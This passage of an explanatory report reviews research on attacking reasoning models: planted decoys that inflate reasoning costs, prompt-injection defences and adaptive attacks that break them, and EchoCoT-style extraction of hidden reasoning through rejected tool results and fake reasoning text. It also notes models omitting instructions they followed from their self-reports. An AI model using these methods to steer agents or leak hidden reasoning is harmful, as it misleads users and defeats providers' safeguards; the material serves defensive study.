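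### Who pays

Kumar and colleagues give a price of $50 per million output tokens for Claude Fable 5. At that price, if a planted page raises the model's reasoning from 1,000 to 20,000 tokens per request, the cost of that reasoning rises from $0.05 to $1.00 per request, or from $500 to $10,000 over 10,000 requests.

Under per-token pricing, the developer whose software sends the requests pays for the extra reasoning. The developer's users often pay nothing or a fixed subscription, so the developer absorbs the cost. A programmer who runs a coding agent on a personal API account pays directly.

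Under flat-rate pricing, the provider pays for the extra computation, at least until the user reaches any usage limit. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), who developed ThinkTrap, note that many services charge a monthly or yearly fee even though longer outputs take more computation. Users lose time however they are charged. If the provider is short of capacity, its other customers may also have to wait.

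### Remedies and their effect on hard questions

A long reasoning trace isn't a reliable sign of an attack. o1 used an average of 6,259 reasoning tokens on the olympiad problems, not far below the 7,146 it averaged on FreshQA questions with a decoy. A token limit low enough to save much money on the decoys would also stop o1 partway through many olympiad problems. A hard limit can also make an attack worse for the user, who gets no answer if the model reaches the limit while working on the decoy.

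A gentler option is to ask the model to stay within a token budget. Zhang and colleagues found that this reduced GPT-5.1's slowdown ratio from 7.6 to 2.1, but DeepSeek-R1's only from 20.8 to 14.6. GPT-5.1's accuracy under attack fell from 81% to 75%. The researchers tested these instructions only on questions with planted text, so it's unclear how much they would reduce accuracy on hard questions with clean documents.

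Removing irrelevant passages looked promising at first. In the original OverThink study, another model filtered the documents for five FreshQA questions. o1 then reasoned less than normal, and all its answers were correct. But Kumar and colleagues noted that o1 might have known the answers without the documents.

In the 2026 revision, they tried filtering on stories in which the model had to piece clues together. With a tailored decoy, filtering removed the slowdown, but accuracy fell from 60% to 30% or 40% (the paper gives both figures). With a general decoy, the slowdown remained and every answer was wrong. The sample was probably very small, since all the accuracy figures are multiples of ten. Still, the result makes sense, because a detail in a mystery may look irrelevant until the reader has solved it. Filtering is also less effective when the planted text is on topic. In Zhang and colleagues'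 tests, it reduced Gemini 2.5 Flash's ratio only from 10.4 to 8.4.

Paraphrasing the documents may disrupt a decoy, but the evidence is inconsistent. In the original study, it stopped the tailored decoys but left the general ones with ratios of 10 or more. In the revision, it stopped the general decoy, but the tailored one still had a ratio of 1.5. Accuracy in the revision's test was 40% to 50%, compared with 60% without an attack or a defence. The original study's paraphrases were also much shorter than the documents, at roughly 1,000 to 1,400 tokens instead of about 7,900. This made them closer to summaries, which may leave out details that a hard question depends on. Filtering and paraphrasing with a model also each add a model call to every request, including the harmless ones.

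An application can cache answers and reuse them for identical or similar questions, a defense that Kumar and colleagues propose but don't test. Caching could keep the developer from paying repeatedly for the same decoy, but the first request would still be expensive. Hard questions are often unusual, so the cache would rarely help with them. If the application accepts loose matches, it might also return the answer to a question that differs in some important detail.

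Another approach is to match the amount of reasoning to the question. Choosing a low effort setting isn't enough. With a decoy, o1 used 4,940 reasoning tokens on low effort and 10,176 on high, but its slowdown ratio was higher on low effort (14, compared with 13). Kumar and colleagues suggest estimating the effort needed from the user's question alone, because planted text could inflate an estimate based on the document. This would work badly when a simple question depends on a complicated document. "Who is the murderer?" is a short question, but GPT-5 normally used about 1,030 reasoning tokens on murder mysteries, seven times as many as on SQuAD.

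A model could also learn to stop when more reasoning is unlikely to help. The Decoder's *Study shows why reasoning models often think far beyond the solution* describes ByteDance research in which models trained to stop sooner used 44.1% fewer tokens and scored slightly higher on average. This is encouraging for hard questions, but the models saved tokens by skipping needless checks after they had found the answer. A model that treats a decoy as part of its task may keep reasoning because the decoy is still unsolved. *Inducing Overthink* (2026), which studies logically inconsistent problems, suggests watching for signs of uncertainty such as "but" and "maybe", though these words are also common when a model is usefully checking a difficult solution.

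Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Goes Astray*, tried to distinguish useful from unhelpful reasoning by tracking how a model divides its attention between the prompt and its own earlier text. When the pattern suggested excessive reflection or a loop, their software shifted the model's attention back towards normal. This reduced the share of responses that ended in loops by an average of 9.8 percentage points across five models and largely preserved performance on ordinary requests. But the method could miss a model solving a planted Sudoku, because the model may make steady progress without repeating itself. The reasoning trace would show the puzzle more directly, but only to someone with access to it.

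## What protects a model's reasoning from planted text?

To protect a model from planted text, developers can train it to give documents less authority than users, or screen documents before it reads them. They can also have the model list the instructions it will follow, or fix the permitted actions before it reads anything untrusted. These defences work much better against commands than against false information. In the kettle example, they might stop a review from making the assistant place an order, but most would do little about a review that falsely claims the glass kettle lasts longer.

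Researchers usually report the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts in which the model does what the attacker wants. They also need to test the model on normal tasks, because a defence that rejected every document would block every attack.

### Training a model to rank instructions by source

An instruction hierarchy ranks instructions by their source. The developer's instructions outrank the user's, and instructions in documents and tool results have no authority. If a shopper asks which kettle to buy, a model that has learned this ranking should answer the question and ignore any instruction in a product review to recommend the glass one.

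Developers teach the ranking by adding planted commands to training examples and rewarding the model for doing the user's task anyway. But the model has to recognise which text came from a document, and Ye and colleagues found that models judge this more by wording than by the official markers. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) add that training often relies on a few hand-written templates, so the model learns to resist little else. Generating attacks automatically didn't fix this in their pilot experiment, where the attacks mostly followed two templates. After training on them, the model fell for an unfamiliar type of attack 30.7% of the time, up from 25.7%.

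The RETA method trains a model to reason about whether its next action follows from the user's task, which stays the same however an attacker rewords the planted text. In an early test on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, ordinary training on attacks cut the success rate of one attack from 57.5% to 40%, and adding this reasoning cut it to 27.5%. The researchers then used reinforcement learning, with a reward for finding varied attacks as well as successful ones. Average success rates across six attacks fell to 2.92% and 3.75% on the two models they tested. These are good results, but the models were small and the researchers ran the attacks themselves.

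Training has been less effective in some commercial models. In *PIArena*, Geng, Yin and colleagues (2026) planted tasks such as adding a phishing link or an advertisement to the answer. GPT-4o-mini carried out these tasks 76% of the time, although OpenAI had trained it to resist planted instructions. The rate was 70% for GPT-5, 83% for Gemini 3 Pro and 31% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the tests by Ye and colleagues, most agents ignored a command to upload a file of secrets. Adding a link to an answer looks less harmful, which may explain part of the difference.

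### Checking documents before the model reads them

A filter examines a document before the main model receives it. PromptGuard and PIGuard use small classifiers to label text as safe or suspicious. PromptArmor uses another language model to find and remove planted instructions, and DataFilter rewrites the document without them. DataSentinel gives a detector model the document and a secret to repeat. If the detector fails to repeat the secret, it has probably followed instructions in the document instead.

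Filters are easy to add because developers don't have to change the main model. But most of them check whether text looks like an attack without taking the user's request into account, so an attacker can reword a command until it looks like ordinary information, as He and colleagues found with several filters. Filters can also flag harmless instructions. If a user asks for a summary of a professor's email, for example, a filter may flag the directions for submitting homework.

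### RedVisor: inspecting the document before answering

*RedVisor* (2026) makes the model write an analysis of the document before it answers. Liu, Zhang and colleagues first gave three open-weight models a correct explanation of the command planted in each document, and the models obeyed none of the commands. The researchers concluded that the models could reject planted commands but often failed to notice them.

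Their system works as follows:

1. The software separates the user's question from the document and numbers the document's sentences.
2. It switches on an adapter, a small trained component attached to the top layer of the model. The model then quotes any suspicious sentences and explains what is wrong with them, or reports that it found none.
3. The software switches off the adapter and tells the model to stop the analysis and answer the question.
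4. The original model answers with the analysis still in its context.

To train the adapter, the researchers took about 52,000 ordinary examples, planted five kinds of command in them and wrote explanations from templates. The adapter has about 70 million parameters, compared with 7 or 8 billion in the models, which training left unchanged.

The table gives the range of attack success rates across the models and attacks in each test. In the agent test, RedVisor only screened the text that GPT-4o would read.

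| Test | Without RedVisor | With RedVisor |
|---|---|---|
| Following instructions about a text | 58–78% | 0–7% |
| Answering questions from retrieved documents | 37–67% | 0–8% |
| Agent tasks with GPT-4o | 36–47% | 3–8% |

RedVisor depends heavily on its adapter. When the researchers asked Llama 3 to inspect the document without the adapter, attacks still succeeded 42% to 66% of the time. The test attacks used new commands but belonged to the same five categories as the training attacks, so the results probably overstate how well RedVisor would handle unfamiliar kinds of attack.

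RedVisor had little effect on normal tasks. On a standard test of answer quality, Llama 3 had a win rate of 85.78% with RedVisor and 87.27% without it. The researchers claim that switching off the adapter mathematically preserves the model's original ability. Switching it off does leave the model with its original weights, but the analysis remains in the context and can still influence the answer.

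RedVisor's added computation comes mainly from the analysis the model writes for every request, even when the documents are clean. RedVisor limits the rest by reusing the calculations the model made when it first read the document, which is possible because the adapter sits above the layers that do most of those calculations. In a test with 1,000 questions, RedVisor was more than twice as fast as a version that used separate copies of the model for inspection and answering. It would still be slower than an undefended model, which doesn't write an analysis.

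### Intent analysis: tracing the instructions a model means to follow

Kang, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Indirect Prompt Injection via Instruction-Following Intent Analysis*, argue that a planted command only matters if the model intends to follow it. Their system, IntentGuard, prompts the model to list the instructions it intends to follow, then checks where each one came from. For example, a professor's homework directions wouldn't raise an alarm unless the model was about to carry them out.

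The software begins the model's reasoning with a sentence that leads it to list the instructions it needs to follow. Just before the model finishes reasoning, the software has it review the list, because the instructions it will follow may have changed. A worked example in the prompt shows the model how to do this. The software then searches the whole input for passages that share words with each listed instruction. If an instruction appears to come from an untrusted document, the software either asks the user for permission or hides the passage and runs the model again.

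The researchers tested the second option on two sets of agent tasks. AgentDojo covers jobs such as banking and booking travel, while Mind2Web covers web browsing. The fixed attack used prewritten templates. In the adaptive attack, a language model repeatedly revised the planted text in response to the defence. Each cell shows the result without IntentGuard, then the result with it.

| Tasks and model | Fixed attack success | Adaptive attack success | Normal tasks completed |
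|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, Qwen3 32B | 46.8% → 4.3% | 72.3% → 9.2% | 77.3% → 77.3% |
| AgentDojo, gpt-oss-20b | 49.1% → 5.1% | 73.1% → 10.4% | 64.9% → 64.9% |
| Mind2Web, Qwen3 32B | 46.2% → 5.2% | 100% → 8.5% | 84.0% → 81.0% |
| Mind2Web, gpt-oss-20b | 48.3% → 6.1% | 72.6% → 10.9% | 74.0% → 74.5% |

IntentGuard raised no false alarms on clean documents. It also helped agents finish the user's task during an attack. Under the adaptive attack, Qwen3 32B completed 68.7% of user tasks on AgentDojo, up from 46.4%.

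The system seems to need only a modest amount of extra computation. Searching for the source of the instructions took less than a tenth of a second, and the system needs no extra training or second model. However, every request includes the worked example and the lists, and hiding a passage means running the model again.

The system depends on the model honestly listing the instructions it follows. Kang and colleagues checked this with Qwen3 32B under the adaptive attack. The model followed 10.9% of the instructions in the test without listing them. These included users' instructions as well as planted ones, so not all of them were successful attacks. Still, the omissions limit the method, and they fit the earlier evidence that models often leave out what influenced them.

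IntentGuard also requires the developer to be able to write into the model's reasoning. Anyone running an open-weight model can do this, but a customer using a commercial model with hidden reasoning generally can't, so the provider would have to build the check into its own service. RedVisor's full system similarly needs access to the model's internals, though customers could run RedVisor separately as a filter.

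### How the defences hold up against persistent attackers

A defence that stops a fixed list of attacks may fail once an attacker can see what gets blocked and try again. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 defences with attacks adapted to each one. Some defences were meant to stop planted text, and others to stop users from obtaining harmful answers. For most of them, the originally reported attack success rate was near zero, but the new attacks broke most of them more than 90% of the time. The attack success rate against Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist planted commands, rose from 2% to 96%. Repeating the user's request after the document had kept the success rate of fixed attacks to as little as 1%, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. PIGuard did best of the four filters tested, but it still failed 71% of the time.

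The researchers also held a competition with more than 500 participants. On a selected set of scenarios, the participants collectively found a successful attack every time, while an automated search found one 69% of the time. This suggests that a defence can do well against automated attacks and still fail against determined people.

RedVisor and IntentGuard weren't among the 12 defences. Both teams ran their own adaptive tests, but IntentGuard's was more convincing because it used a language model to rewrite the planted text, much like one of the methods that worked for Nasr and colleagues. RedVisor's test optimised a string of text to make the adapter miss the command, and the attack's average success rate rose only from 3–4% to 4–7%. Nasr and colleagues consider that kind of optimisation unreliable against language models, so the small increase is weak evidence that RedVisor would resist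 a better attacker.

Geng and colleagues built PIArena to compare defences under the same conditions. They tested eight defences on 13 datasets, covering question answering, summarising, information extraction, search and code completion. The fixed attack stated the planted task directly. The adaptive attack rewrote the task in ten styles, then revised those versions based on how the defence responded. The table shows averages across the datasets.

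| Defence | Method | Score on clean documents | Fixed attack success | Adaptive attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 74% | 56% | 99% |
| PISanitizer | Removes planted instructions | 74% | 11% | 86% |
| SecAlign++ | Trains the model | 58% | 4% | 21% |
| DataFilter | Rewrites the document | 63% | 37% | 58% |
| PromptArmor | Removes instructions using a second model | 74% | 50% | 92% |
| DataSentinel | Tests whether the document distracts a detector | 55% | 26% | 45% |
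| PromptGuard | Classifies the text | 66% | 30% | 92% |
| PIGuard | Classifies the text | 72% | 27% | 79% |
| Attention Tracker | Examines the model's attention | 15% | 0% | 1% |

None of the defences combined strong protection against adaptive attacks with normal performance. Attention Tracker stopped nearly all attacks, but mostly by rejecting documents whether or not they were clean. SecAlign++ protected best among the usable defences, but it reduced performance considerably.

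The averages also hide large differences between tasks. Without an attack, DataSentinel scored 99% on questions about short Wikipedia passages, but 8% when the model had to find the right passage in a long text. SecAlign++ reduced the code completion score from 61% to 22%. A developer would therefore need to test a defence on their own application.

Newer models can resist much more, at least when attackers reuse old attacks. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) report that attacks carried over from a public competition succeeded less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. They then ran a harder test, in which 16 agents worked together on each of 100 scenarios, sharing notes and making up to 320 attempts. The goal was always a harmless action unrelated to the user's task,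 so the model couldn't reject it just because it looked dangerous.

When Gemini 4 Argon ran the attacks, the most resistant target was Gemini 4 Argon itself, which resisted in 66% of scenarios. Three earlier Gemini models resisted in 1% to 10%, and the open-weight models Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in 1% each. The researchers had switched off Google's defences outside the Gemini models, so these figures measure the resistance of the models, not of Google's products. In a separate test with those defences on, an attack on Gemini 3.6 Flash succeeded in 6 of 80 scenarios. But that test used a different attacker, different tasks and at most 25 attempts, so it doesn't show how much the outside defences helped.

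Kurakin and colleagues also tested whether hiding a model's reasoning protects it from steering. Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted 73% of attacks when the attacker couldn't see its reasoning and 61% when the attacker could. Hiding the reasoning was associated with 8 percentage points more resistance for Gemini 4 Argon and 2 points more for each of the two older models. With 100 scenarios, the smaller differences could be chance, but all four models resisted more attacks when their reasoning was hidden. Hiding the reasoning seems to help a little by denying attackers feedback, though it clearly doesn't stop them.

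### Designs that restrict what the model can do

Another approach is to limit the consequences if planted text does influence the model. CaMeL, as He and colleagues describe it, plans a task before reading untrusted text, so the text can't redirect the plan. If a shopper asks for a comparison of two kettles, the plan might be to fetch the reviews, compare them and write an answer. A review could include an instruction to email the shopper's address to the seller, but the plan has no step for sending email. FIDES, a related design, controls how information can move through the system.

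This protection has the major advantage of not depending on recognising the attacker's wording. But Kang and colleagues note that strict rules can make an agent less useful. Some tasks, such as "do everything on the list in this email", can't be fully planned in advance. For these, Kang and colleagues argue that the user should explicitly mark the relevant text as trusted. The adaptive tests by Nasr, He, Geng, Kurakin and their colleagues didn't cover CaMeL, so they don't show how well an implementation of it would withstand the same attacks.

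Ordinary software can also check the model's output. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine defensive set-ups with more than 20,000 adaptive attacks on models that had been given secrets to protect. Every set-up that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The one that succeeded used application code to check each response before the user received it, and it leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. This works well for secrets because the developer knows in advance what must not appear, but a developer can't list every bad recommendation in advance.

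### Why a biased judgement can still get through

Suppose the shopper asks the assistant to buy whichever kettle will last longer. A secure design could limit the assistant to reading the reviews and ordering one of the two kettles. The planted review then can't make it buy something else or send the payment details to the seller. But if the model concludes from the review that warranty length is the best guide to durability, the assistant will buy the glass kettle, as the attacker intended, using only authorised actions.

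The other defences have the same gap. IntentGuard would find only the shopper's instruction to compare the kettles and buy one, because a claim about warranties isn't an instruction. RETA would find that buying a kettle follows from the user's task. RedVisor's training covers commands and tricks for disguising them, but not false facts or poor standards of judgement. Its tests checked whether the model printed a particular string or took an unauthorised action, so they couldn't detect a subtler change in the model's conclusions.

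Geng and colleagues measured this gap by planting false information in documents that a model used to answer questions. The information supported a wrong answer and didn't have to include an instruction. The table compares this attack with the fixed attack on the same dataset.

| Defence | Planted task succeeded | False information succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 81% |
| PISanitizer | 10% | 67% |
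| SecAlign++ | 5% | 58% |
| DataFilter | 30% | 78% |
| PromptArmor | 49% | 82% |

SecAlign++ prevented about nine in ten planted tasks that would otherwise have succeeded, but fewer than three in ten false answers. DataSentinel did better on false information, reducing its success rate to a still high 44%. Attention Tracker reduced it to 1%, but also scored zero on this dataset with clean documents.

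False premises are harder to block because a defence needs knowledge of the subject to reject them, as with the advice about warranties. Ranking instructions by source doesn't help, because reviewers with no authority to give the assistant orders can still legitimately report that a kettle leaked.

It can also be hard to tell a command from a premise. In one test by Nasr and colleagues, planted text changed what a model was classifying by redefining the terms of the task. The output still looked normal, and the attack bypassed DataSentinel every time. The researchers warned that such changes could be very hard to detect. Geng and colleagues cite OpenAI's similar observation that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, and that stopping them without enough context amounts to detecting misinformation.

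Geng and colleagues suggest that future defences check the content itself. The shopper's assistant could record the same facts from every review, such as how long each kettle lasted and whether it leaked, and compare those before considering anyone's advice. That would make it harder for one persuasive review to determine the result. It wouldn't help much if the seller posted fifty false reports of leaking steel kettles, because the assistant would then be reasoning correctly from false evidence.

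## Can a model be made to repeat its own hidden reasoning?

Customers can sometimes get a model to copy out its hidden reasoning, because the model has to read that reasoning to use it. Encryption protects a reasoning trace only while the customer's software holds it. Once the provider decrypts the trace and returns it to the model's input, it stays secret only if the model refuses to copy it or the provider catches the copy before it reaches the customer.

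Panfilov and colleagues point out that this limits what context binding can do. Binding can stop a customer from giving the block to a different model, which *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also reports doing to extract reasoning. But it can't stop the original model from copying its reasoning in the original conversation. They conclude that providers must train models to refuse requests to transcribe reasoning, however innocent the requests look, and list this as future work.

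### A copy or a fresh explanation

Suppose the assistant recommends the steel kettle, and the shopper asks it to write out exactly how it reached that conclusion. If the system has already dropped the reasoning, the assistant can't copy it. It can still work out a sensible explanation from the visible conversation, but that explanation may leave out a mistake the assistant made the first time.

*EchoCoT* (Qu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) asked three open-source models 360 questions each and, after each answer, asked the model to reproduce its full reasoning. None of the replies came close to a word-for-word copy. At the time, the usual rule was to discard reasoning from earlier turns. Newer OpenAI and Anthropic models usually keep it, so they may now have an earlier trace to copy.

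Reasoning from the current request is easier to access because it is in the model's context while the model writes its answer, and it stays there if the model pauses to call a tool. Even then, a model asked for its reasoning may write a new version instead of copying the original.

The best way to tell whether a model has repeated its hidden reasoning is to compare its text with the hidden trace from the same run, and then with traces from other runs on the same question. Two good solutions to a maths problem will share numbers and steps, so a general resemblance is weak evidence of copying. A long word-for-word match that includes the false starts is very hard to explain without copying. With commercial models, outsiders have only indirect evidence, such as whether the text is about as long as the provider says the reasoning was.

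### Examples that show reasoning in the answer

Lu and colleagues tried to get models to show their reasoning in the answer, despite instructions to keep it all in the hidden part of the response. Before each question, they placed three worked examples with the reasoning in the visible response, formatted like the output of a computer program. They generated these examples with Qwen3 14B, an open-weight model, so an attacker wouldn't need any of a commercial model's reasoning to start with. In some tests, Qwen3 14B was also the target.

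The researchers think the formatting matters because models learn to keep reasoning private mainly in ordinary conversation, while training on code teaches them to reproduce a program's output faithfully. They compared Qwen3 14B's visible text with its hidden trace using ROUGE-L, which measures from 0 to 1 how much wording two texts share in the same order. When they replaced the code formatting with plain labels, the score fell from 0.50 to 0.35. The examples still had a large effect without the formatting, since a plain request to repeat the reasoning scored only 0.13.

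The table compares the visible text with two hidden traces, one that the model produced for the question under normal conditions and one from the same response as the visible text.

| Model | Similarity to normal trace | Similarity to trace from same response |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 0.32 | 0.62 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.29 | 0.64 |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 0.16 | 0.62 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.09 | 0.19 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.22 | 0.26 |
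| Gemma 4 31B | 0.36 | 0.62 |

Lu and colleagues call Qwen3.6 27B essentially immune because its visible text had little in common with its normal trace. But that text matched the reasoning from the same response about as closely as it did for the models they consider vulnerable. The examples seem to have changed how Qwen reasoned, and it then repeated much of that changed reasoning in its visible text. In a further test, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's match was even closer, at 0.87.

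One published example of such a match involves a simple question about the probability of picking a pink tie. Qwen3 14B's visible text repeated long passages of its hidden trace word for word, but left out a closing section in which the model had checked its total again.

However, another test suggests that copying may be less common than the table implies. The researchers ran the attack several times on each question and compared each visible text with the hidden traces from all the runs. For Qwen3 14B, the text scored 0.197 against the trace from its own run and 0.181 against those from other runs. A copy should match its own trace much better than that. Both scores are also far below the 0.62 in the main test, a discrepancy the researchers don't explain. The study therefore shows that prompting can elicit reasoning similar to the model's own, and sometimes a partial copy of it, but not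 that prompting reliably recovers the hidden trace.

An appendix reports a test on Gemini 3.5 Flash, the only model in the study without open weights. The model gave reasoning in the expected format 94% of the time, averaging 1,607 tokens. Without the hidden trace, nobody can tell whether the model copied any of this reasoning from it.

Training offered some protection. A version of SecAlign, which trains models to resist planted commands, cut Qwen3 14B's similarity score from 0.48 to 0.15. But the share of matching answers also fell from 34% to 13%, so the defence, or the combination of defence and attack, seriously disrupted the model's work. Two defences that didn't retrain the model barely changed how often it gave reasoning in the expected format.

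### EchoCoT: asking again between tool calls

EchoCoT uses the pause when a model calls a tool. As in the taxi example, the model's earlier reasoning stays in the sequence because the model needs it when the tool's result arrives. Whoever supplies that result can therefore add text to the sequence while the reasoning is still there.

In EchoCoT, the attacker is a customer who supplies both the question and the tool. The customer asks the model to solve the question and then record its reasoning with the tool. The model usually sends a short, tidy account. The tool then returns a message saying that the account was rejected and a fuller one is required. The model tries again, with its original reasoning still available. The customer reads each attempt as it reaches the tool.

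The tool result is planted text that steers the model into disclosing its reasoning. Customers plant it in their own conversations to get reasoning the provider wants to keep hidden, whereas the stranger in the kettle example plants text to mislead the shopper. A dishonest tool supplier might try the same thing on other people's assistants, but Qu and colleagues tested only an attacker who chose both the question and the tool result.

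The attacker can't see the hidden trace, but can judge each attempt by its length, because providers report how many reasoning tokens they charge for. A reasoning summary, if there is one, gives a rough check on the content. The researchers had another model use these signals to improve the planted text on 540 practice questions. They then settled on one text for each target model and tested it on 360 new questions in maths, science, coding and everyday reasoning.

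The researchers could check the results for the open-source models against the real traces. They counted an extraction as successful if its length was within 10% of the trace's length and it reproduced at least 90% of the trace's tokens in exactly matching stretches. The strict version required a length within 1% and a 99% match.

| Method | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3.5-Plus | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
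| Asking after the answer | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Lu and colleagues' examples | 0.3% | 1.9% | 0.8% |
| EchoCoT, handwritten text | 36% | 2% | 21% |
| EchoCoT, improved text | 66% | 31% | 42% |
| EchoCoT, improved text, strict test | 46% | 23% | 31% |

In one case, DeepSeek-V4-Flash used 21,106 reasoning tokens on a physics question, and the extracted text had 21,109. Only three of 1,132 lines differed, and only in mathematical notation. This is strong evidence of copying, because a model writing a fresh explanation wouldn't reproduce the trace that closely.

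The copied trace may still differ from the one the model would have produced if it hadn't been asked to use the tool. The final answers matched the models' ordinary answers 84% to 93% of the time, which suggests that the request didn't change most of the reasoning.

No first attempt met the standard on any model, and successes began only when the models were asked a second time. Most failures came from text that was too long or, more often, too short. The researchers found no refusals among the short texts. Very long traces were harder to copy. On DeepSeek-V4-Flash, EchoCoT recovered 32% of traces longer than 16,000 tokens, compared with 59% to 86% in the shorter length groups.

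Summaries helped the attacker considerably. When the researchers improved the planted text without summaries, using length alone, success fell to 51% on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 6% on Qwen3.5-Plus and 16% on GLM-5.2. Another model wrote the summaries for this test, and they were about a fifth to a quarter as long as the trace. A provider's shorter summaries might help less.

### EchoCoT on commercial models

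Qu and colleagues also tested three smaller Gemini models (2.5 Flash, 3.1 Flash-Lite and 3.5 Flash) and two Claude models (Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6) on 400 questions. These models better resisted open demands for their reasoning, so the researchers added text that imitated the model's own reasoning and argued for complying. They took this approach from Ye and colleagues' work on role confusion.

| Model | Length within 10% | Length off by 10–30% | Summary claims supported |
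|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 37% | 22% | 95% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 32% | 30% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 19% | 11% | 85% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 69% | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 17% | 66% | 99% |

The last column gives the average share of claims in the provider's summary that the extracted text supported. It covers only texts that had a summary and whose length was within 30% of the reported figure.

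The results are consistent with copying but don't prove it. The researchers tuned the planted text to produce the right length and then kept whichever attempt came closest, so some agreement in length was likely even without copying. They also had to estimate length with a different tokenizer from the provider's, which could make even a perfect copy seem too long or too short. Most of the summary could also be supported by a new account of the same solution, written without copying the original reasoning.

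The content of the extracted text is more suggestive. One text from Gemini 3.5 Flash included an imagined Google search and switched to Chinese while trying to recall a textbook. Others contained detailed working that the summaries left out. Such passages would be odd in a polished explanation, though a model trying to write something that looked like reasoning might produce them. EchoCoT probably recovered some real reasoning from these models, but how much is unclear.

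EchoCoT failed to recover the traces of OpenAI's GPT models. In one reply, o4-mini flagged the demand as a probable injection and cited a policy against revealing its reasoning. In another test, however, it disclosed text matching a publicly reported version of its system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. Qu and colleagues reported their findings to Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, and are not publicly releasing the planted text they developed for commercial models.

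They tested possible defences only on the open-source models, using 100 questions. Removing the reasoning after the first tool call reduced average success from 46% to zero, which confirms that the attack depends on the reasoning still being present. But models need that reasoning to finish tasks with tools. A system prompt telling the model to distrust tool results and keep its reasoning private reduced average success to 5%. After the attacker adapted, the average rose to 10%, and success on DeepSeek-V4-Flash was 29%.

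Hiding the reasoning-token count was less effective. It cut the attack's success rate to 15%, but the rate rose to 30% once the attacker estimated the count from the total on the bill. Removing the total as well kept the rate between 12% and 15%, but customers then couldn't check their bills.

### Giving the model somewhere else to reason

A customer can also get readable reasoning by having the model write it out as visible text. In *Capable yet Parsimonious*, Luo, Ren and colleagues (2026) switched off hidden reasoning in commercial models and required them to write their reasoning into a tool before answering. The tool only kept the text in the conversation. GPT-6 Astra doesn't let customers switch off hidden reasoning, so the researchers used its lowest reasoning setting.

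The table shows accuracy on 80 competition maths problems.

| Model | No hidden reasoning or tool | Hidden reasoning, high effort | Reasoning in the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 73% | 86% | 85% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43% | 78% | 81% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25% | 98% | 91% |
| GPT-6 Astra | not available | 98% | 94% |

The large gains in accuracy show that the models used the text to solve the problems, so it isn't an explanation written after the fact. It isn't a recovered trace either, because most of these models had no hidden trace to recover. Luo and colleagues call it "extracted" reasoning, but acknowledge that they can't tell whether it matches what a closed model would have written in private.

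They directly compared reasoning written in the tool with ordinary reasoning traces from DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GLM-5.2. Text from the tool scored 0.19 and 0.17 for similarity to the models' ordinary traces, while two ordinary traces for the same problem scored 0.20 against each other. The models therefore seem to have reasoned in much the same way in the tool as they ordinarily do. These figures also make it less certain how much copying occurred in Lu and colleagues' repeated runs, where text scored about 0.20 against its own trace. Two independent attempts scored about the same here, although the models and questions were different.

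Asking for reasoning in the ordinary answer was much less effective than asking for it in the tool. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 36% of the problems in the ordinary answer, whether the researchers asked simply for its working or for an exhaustive account. It tended to write a neat solution instead of exploring the problem. In the tool, it solved 81% with a simple description and 91% with one that asked for an exhaustive account.

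GPT-6 Astra, by contrast, wrote less in the tool when given the exhaustive description, and used an average of 1,386 hidden reasoning tokens. With another wording, it used an average of 14, and none on 94% of the problems. When the researchers raised the hidden reasoning setting to high on 47 of the problems, Astra solved them all but used some hidden reasoning on 29 of them. The visible text may therefore have been an incomplete record of its work.

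### How the frontier models reasoned

Luo and colleagues used the text from the tool to compare how the models solve problems. On the maths problems, Astra averaged about 1,750 tokens, including its answer, compared with 3,900 for Sol, 16,300 for Opus 4.8 and 27,900 for Sonnet 5. The researchers had given the models different instructions, which could explain part of the difference. But the models ranked in the same order when they reasoned privately, so Astra's brevity is probably real.

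Astra saved space partly by skipping routine steps. In a chemistry question, it added 48, 18 and 36 to count a molecule's outer electrons, without first stating how many each kind of atom contributes. Sol and Opus 4.8 wrote out those contributions. Astra still planned, explored and checked its work in roughly the same proportions as the other models.

Astra also followed fewer alternative paths. The researchers had another model divide each text into steps and arrange them as a tree, with a new branch wherever the reasoning returned to an earlier stage. Astra's median tree had 27 steps, compared with 60 for Sol, 96 for Opus 4.8 and 136 for Sonnet 5, but the trees of all four models were similarly deep. This suggests that Astra found a workable approach sooner, though it may have tried and rejected others without writing them down.

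Astra's reasoning, which skipped steps, was harder for some other models to use. The researchers gave each model's reasoning, without the separate final answer, to a range of other models with their own hidden reasoning switched off. Given Astra's reasoning, stronger models did almost as well as Astra had, while Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Nano did better than they had unaided but fell well short of Astra. Sometimes a model gave a different answer even though the text stated the correct one. Reasoning from Sol and Opus 4.8 transferred to all the models with little loss. Astra's text differed from Sol's and Opus 4.8's in more than length, so the experiment doesn't prove that brevity caused the problem.

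The method failed completely on three newer Claude models. Opus 5 refused to reason in the tool, but showed its working on the same maths problem when asked directly. Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 returned errors when given the required settings. Luo and colleagues couldn't tell whether these limits came from the models' training or from Anthropic's software around them.

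## How did weaker models come to reveal stronger models' reasoning?

A customer can ask a model to repeat its hidden reasoning, as in the EchoCoT study, but some of the strongest models resist. In 2026, researchers got around this by giving a stronger model's encrypted reasoning block to a weaker model from the same provider and asking the weaker model to write out the contents.

### Green's weekend of tests

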